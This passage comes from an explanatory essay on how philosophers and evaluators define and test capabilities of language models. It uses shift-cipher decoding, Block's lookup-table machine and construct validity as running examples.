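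Millière and Rathkopf also offer a way to tell whether a failure reflects a real limit on a model's competence. The cause of a failure is separate from the competence if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. By this standard, the preference for likely answers in the cipher tests is not clearly separate, because it causes mistakes on unlikely sentences but also corrects them on likely ones. The score on unlikely sentences may therefore understate how well a model decodes, but the score on likely sentences overstates it.

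Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite error, dismissing a method because people don't use it. They judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. GPT-J does arithmetic by representing numbers on circles, which is nothing like the arithmetic taught in school, but that difference alone is no reason to dismiss its method.

### What "trying" and "reliably" mean

Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to define a capability. Reliable success under some conditions isn't enough to show that a model can do something, though they think researchers usually treat it as enough. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

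They therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. By "trying" they mean only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. They don't assume that models have intentions, and they suggest a test of behaviour:

- A change that matters to the task should change the output. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should change.
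- A change that doesn't matter should leave the output alone. If "+" becomes "plus", the answer should stay the same.

The model instructed to output 57 still outputs 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so it isn't trying to add. A model that passes this test but gets the sum wrong has tried to add and failed.

"Reliably" means over many questions, but Harding and Sharadin set no percentage. The right threshold depends on the capability. For something like hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern. The conditions include the prompt and how the model picks its tokens. One good set of conditions is enough, so a model that succeeds with one prompt and fails with ten others still has the capability. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the car-wash question with a long prompt don't show that it lacked the capability, provided the short prompt did more than make it favour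 driving.

In practice, an evaluator would write many questions, run them under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculate the success rate for the rest. Harding and Sharadin want the evaluator to choose in advance the test for what counts as an attempt.

The cipher results show a problem with discarding outputs. When GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl", it gave the right answer to a slightly different cipher text. Because the answer stayed the same when a letter that matters changed, a strict evaluator could discard the error as a non-attempt. An evaluator who discarded every such error would conclude that GPT-4 decodes almost perfectly. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by treating the evidence as weaker when the model tries on fewer questions. It would be more sensible to count an output as an attempt if it responds to *most* of the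 changes that matter. "Own" would then be a failed attempt, though this doesn't follow from the definition itself.

### A heuristic that works within limits

Critics often contrast a real ability with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that happens to give the right answers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives reasons to think this contrast is too sharp. For Yetman, an internal state represents some feature of the world or of the input if it meets four conditions:

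- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- The state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

None of these conditions requires the representation to be accurate everywhere. A map of Toronto that is accurate only for the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Similarly, a heuristic that is reliable throughout some domain may count as representing that domain, even if it fails elsewhere.

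Yetman applies this to the suggestion that language models do "approximate retrieval", finding a stored item that roughly matches the input. For example, a translator could store English words as sets of letter pairs. It stores "cat" as {ca, at} with the translation "chat", and "kitten" as {ki, it, tt, te, en} with the translation "chaton". The new word "kitty" has the pairs {ki, it, tt, ty}, three of which match "kitten", so the translator correctly produces "chaton". Yetman counts the stored sets as representations, so approximate retrieval is a way of using representations, not an alternative to them.

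This translator works almost as the n-gram hypothesis says a language model does, but with letters in place of words. It also shows how little it can mean to say that a system "represents" something. "Cattle" shares two letter pairs with "cat" and one with "kitten", so the translator would output "chat". It represents spelling, which is a fair guide to meaning only among some words. An evaluator who wants to know whether it represents meaning has to include words like "cattle", for which spelling and meaning lead to different translations.

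### Block's machine

Suppose a system never failed, however unfamiliar the question. Would it still matter how it produced its answers? The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that it would. He imagined a machine that works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly.
2. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next sentence.
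3. When the person replies, the machine looks for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and continues in the same way.

Block's machine prints only copies of stored strings, but its conversation is as sensible as a person's. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

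Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. He accepts that the machine has the *capacity* to reply sensibly. Harding and Sharadin similarly concede that Kevin could fairly be called able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase there is. So where a system's success comes from may matter to whether it thinks but not to whether it can do the task, provided it would succeed on every possible input.

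Not everyone accepts even the claim about intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the table could be an optimised version of an intelligent program. For example, a program that adds two digits can work out all 100 sums in advance and store them in a table. If someone could do the same with a program that modelled a human mind, McDermott thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we would have granted the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

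No real language model could be Block's machine, because the table is far too big. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, with about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That makes

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations

A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds about 10^13 bits. Block answers that his machine only needs to be logically possible, not buildable, which is fair for an argument about what intelligence is. But a real model has limited storage, so if it converses sensibly on almost any subject, it must be building its replies out of reusable parts.

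That doesn't show that any particular answer came from a general method. A model could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and it could combine a large memory with a few tricks, as Block suggests for a more practical version of his machine. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, therefore propose treating memory lookup as the null hypothesis, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out. Yetman describes a test of this kind, in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible lines of play. The model then chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, which a table of its training games couldn't have done. The best model trained without the gap did so 99.99% of the time.

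A lookup table can also be a method. A table of 650 entries, one for each of 26 letters under each of 25 shifts, can decode any shift cipher one letter at a time, but a table of whole sentences, however large, can't decode a sentence that isn't in it. So the relevant evidence is how large the stored pieces are and whether the system combines them correctly.

### One model that scores 90% and 45%

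We can compare these accounts using a hypothetical model that decodes 90% of likely sentences and 45% of unlikely ones. The two sets have the same average length and number of tokens, and the model has seen none of the sentences before.

Familiar answers alone can't explain the model's 90% score on likely sentences. If they could, the model would get almost none of the unlikely sentences right, because a 20-word sentence is too long to decode by luck. It got 45% of them right. If each sentence has 80 letters and mistakes are independent, a score of 45% means getting about one letter in 100 wrong, and a score of 90% means about one in 760. This is only a rough guide, because a model often gets a whole word wrong, but it shows that a small weakness in decoding can cause a big gap between sentence scores.

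The other accounts give more useful answers.

| Account | Can the model decode shift ciphers? | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness strategy | We should be less confident that it has a general ability | Whether another explanation fits the failures equally well |
| Millière and Rathkopf | Perhaps, because something else may be hiding its competence | Whether the gap closes when it has more time or simpler instructions |
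| Harding and Sharadin | Ordinary English, probably yes; any message, not under these conditions | A prompt with which it reliably decodes unlikely sentences too |
| Yetman | It may represent the cipher, at least within ordinary English | Whether changing its internal state changes the decoded letters as expected |
| Block | It has a partial capacity, and the scores can't show whether it is intelligent | How it produces its answers |

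Machine-learning researchers have proposed more statistical definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says a model has a capability if its average performance stays well above a baseline and survives minor changes to the question and prompt. The baseline for decoding is close to zero, so even 45% is well above it. Whether the model meets the definition then depends on whether replacing a likely sentence with an unlikely one counts as a minor change. It does for anyone following the cipher's rule, though a fluent reader would notice a large difference between the sentences.

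*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model as capable of solving a given problem if its chance of success exceeds a set threshold, which rules out lucky guesses. Under this definition, the 45% is ambiguous. The model might decode the same 45 sentences out of 100 every time, or it might decode each of the 100 about 45% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, it would have the capability for 45 sentences in the first case and for none in the second. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by running the model on each sentence many times.

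Most of these accounts call for testing the model again under better conditions. If its score on unlikely sentences rises to about 90%, the model had an ability that the original test didn't show. If the score stays at 45% whatever the conditions, the model has a decoding method, but its bias toward likely English often overrides the result. Saying that this model can or can't decode would be misleading without specifying which messages.

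The example is plausible. OpenAI's o1 had similar scores even though it wrote out its steps, so a lack of working space is a poor explanation for o1's scores.

### What evaluators should do

Evaluators can avoid much of this argument by designing better tests. They should write or generate fresh items after the model's training has ended, because n-gram filters miss reworded copies of test questions. A fresh item can still be a familiar kind of problem, so they should also decide in advance how an item must differ from published examples to count as new.

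Each item should have a matched partner that needs the same steps but has a less likely answer, as the shuffled sentences did. It also helps to test people on the same pairs, if they get the same preparation as the models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at handling sentences nested inside other sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did at least as well as the people.

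Scores should be reported separately for likely and unlikely answers, because an average depends on the mixture. If 90% of a test's answers are likely, the imagined model scores

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5%

The same model scores 67.5% when there are equal numbers of likely and unlikely answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) generalises this idea by defining a capability as a stable pattern over "slices", or groups of similar test items. One failed item is not enough to diagnose a weakness, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misread the answer.

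Evaluators can also find out where a model goes wrong by giving it the results of earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's normal score with its scores when those results are correct or deliberately wrong. In the cipher test, an evaluator could supply the correct letters O, W and L. If the model still wrote "own", the error would be in putting the word together rather than in decoding the letters.

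Others can use any of this only if the evaluators report it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what a reader needs to know, including the exact model version, the prompts, the tools and the token limit. They also recommend analysing when and why models fail, and distinguishing the quality a test is meant to assess from the number used to measure it.

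That last distinction concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe several signs of it. Scores on a good test of decoding should agree with scores on other decoding tests and differ from scores on tests of other abilities. If they rise and fall with scores on a test of fluent English, the test may be measuring fluency. The test should also resemble the intended use. Someone who wants to decode newspaper articles can mostly rely on the 90% figure, but someone who wants to decode passwords should expect worse than the 45%.

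Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, tries to measure construct validity statistically. Psychologists estimate hidden abilities from the way people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. With language models this goes wrong, because larger models do better at nearly everything, so the main "ability" that emerges is mostly size. Computer scientists have methods that take size into account, but these ignore errors in the benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches:

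model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, plus error

Kearns fitted this method to results from a public leaderboard. After allowing for complexity, it described the scores better than the psychologists' method did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method did.

However, a statistical method can separate two abilities only if some of the tests separate them. If the right answer on every benchmark is ordinary text, a preference for ordinary text raises all the scores together, and the method can't distinguish it from skill. Leaderboards would need to include matched items whose right answers are unlikely text before a method like this could separate the two.
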